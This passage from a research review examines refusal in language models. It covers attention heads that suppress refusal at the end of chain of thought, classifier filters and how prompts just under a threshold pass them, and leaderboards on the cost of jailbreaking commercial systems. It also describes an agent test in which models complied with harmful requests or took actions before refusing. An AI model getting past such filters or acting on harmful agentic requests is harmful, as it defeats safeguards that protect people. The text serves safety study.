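Other reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal until the reasoning is nearly over. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that the signal then drops suddenly in the short, fixed text that closes the chain of thought. In models with better safety training, the signal doesn't drop during similar closing text, and in some it rises. The paper traces the drop to a small set of attention heads in the later layers that reduce the signal. Switching them off brought attack success rates in poorly aligned models below 10%.

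This probe, like some of the earlier ones, may have measured harm as much as refusal, because all its examples of refusal came from harmful requests. The head experiment avoids that problem because it changed how often the model gave harmful answers. It suggests that these models had a working tendency to refuse, but something suppressed it just before the answer.

When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and refusals increased. Yang and colleagues found the opposite, that steering overturned more refusals when the model had no chain of thought. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues used only requests that their model normally refused, so the original chains had led to refusals. A chain of thought can support or undermine refusal, depending on what it contains. *When Thinking Backfires* also reports that some attention heads help the model refuse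 by attending less to the chain of thought, which limits the influence of rationalisation.

None of these experiments changes only the policy, which would be the most direct test of whether a written rule affects the model's answers. Researchers could let a model recall its policy, replace the relevant clause with one that permits the request, and sample the rest of the reasoning many times. If the model follows the written rule, its answers should change for the requests that the clause covers and stay the same for others. If it still refuses, it was mostly citing the rule for a refusal it would have made anyway. A partial change would mean that the clause is one influence among several.

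### The model and the system around it

Many of the filters that companies use to screen prompts and answers are classifiers. Such a classifier computes a score for how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that reaches a threshold. For a filter on the prompt, with score $s(x)$ and threshold $\tau$, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$P_{\text{system}}(\text{harm}\mid x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau\\ P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}\mid x) & \text{if } s(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

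A filter that blocks a prompt acts as a real switch, because the chance of harmful help is zero however many times someone sends that prompt. A filter on answers reduces the risk but may not remove it. If a model gives harmful help 1% of the time, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful answers would lower the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts from 63% to about 10%, assuming its misses are independent.

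A filter that either blocks or passes a prompt still relies on a learned, graded score. With a threshold of 0.8, it blocks a prompt that scores 0.81 and passes one that scores 0.79, though the classifier hardly distinguishes between them. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one blocks more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. Some filters are also not fully separate from the main model, since they use probes on its activations. But a harmful prompt that passes a filter of this kind does literally bypass a rule, whether or not that description also fits jailbreaks that overcome the model's own refusals.

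Public comparisons of AI safety often mix refusals by the model with refusals by a separate filter. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models locally without any safety classifiers. A closed model's refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model itself, which can't happen with the open models. This testing method is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated user would encounter, but it doesn't compare the models alone on equal terms.

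How often the filter is responsible probably varies widely between services and subjects. Li and colleagues' figure of about 2% of harmful requests blocked is an average over 16 models, and a developer may filter requests about biological weapons much more strictly than most other requests.

Tests of current commercial systems under attack have the same ambiguity. They can't show whether a system held because its model refused or because a filter stepped in. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that safeguards against help with chemical weapons fail within one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. In its July tests, less than $300 broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6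 Sol withstood the attacks. Such results are useful to anyone deciding which system to trust, but they are poor evidence about deliberative alignment.

A deployed system can change even if its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Most results were stable between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A sudden change that large suggests that someone altered the system, though the test can't show whether the change was in the model, its preset instructions or a filter. Researchers therefore need access to the network itself to study refusal inside it.

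### Refusing an action

An agent can do harm without writing a harmful answer, because its tool calls act on files, accounts and other systems. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a December test of such agents by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations, concerning cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in an environment isolated from real accounts.

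On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied at least once in five runs with 28.8% of the requests. For the most permissive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, these figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If every request had had the same 44.2% chance in each run, the model would have complied at least once with about 95% of them, so the chance of compliance must vary considerably between requests, as it does with text answers. Some requests must also have had mixed results across the five runs, because otherwise the model would have complied at least once with only 44.2% of them.

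Agents that began with a tool call complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. This resembles the importance of the opening words in a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't show that the first step caused the outcome. An agent may begin with text because it is already likely to refuse, and permissive models may be quicker to use tools.

Agents also seem more likely to refuse after making a tool call than chatbots are after an agreeable opening. In 29.5% of cases, the agent eventually refused but had already acted once. Some of those first actions may have been harmless, such as listing files, but a later refusal does not undo a harmful one.

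Arena counted the agents' actions but did not measure how probable each one was. None of the studies described so far measures the probabilities that a model gives to alternative tool calls when someone asks an agent for harmful help, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a measurement. With an open model, researchers could compute the probability of a call from its tokens, as they do for a sentence. They would then have to add up the probabilities of the many calls that have the same effect. An agent can also cause harm through a series of calls that each look harmless, so measuring only its next call could miss most of the risk.
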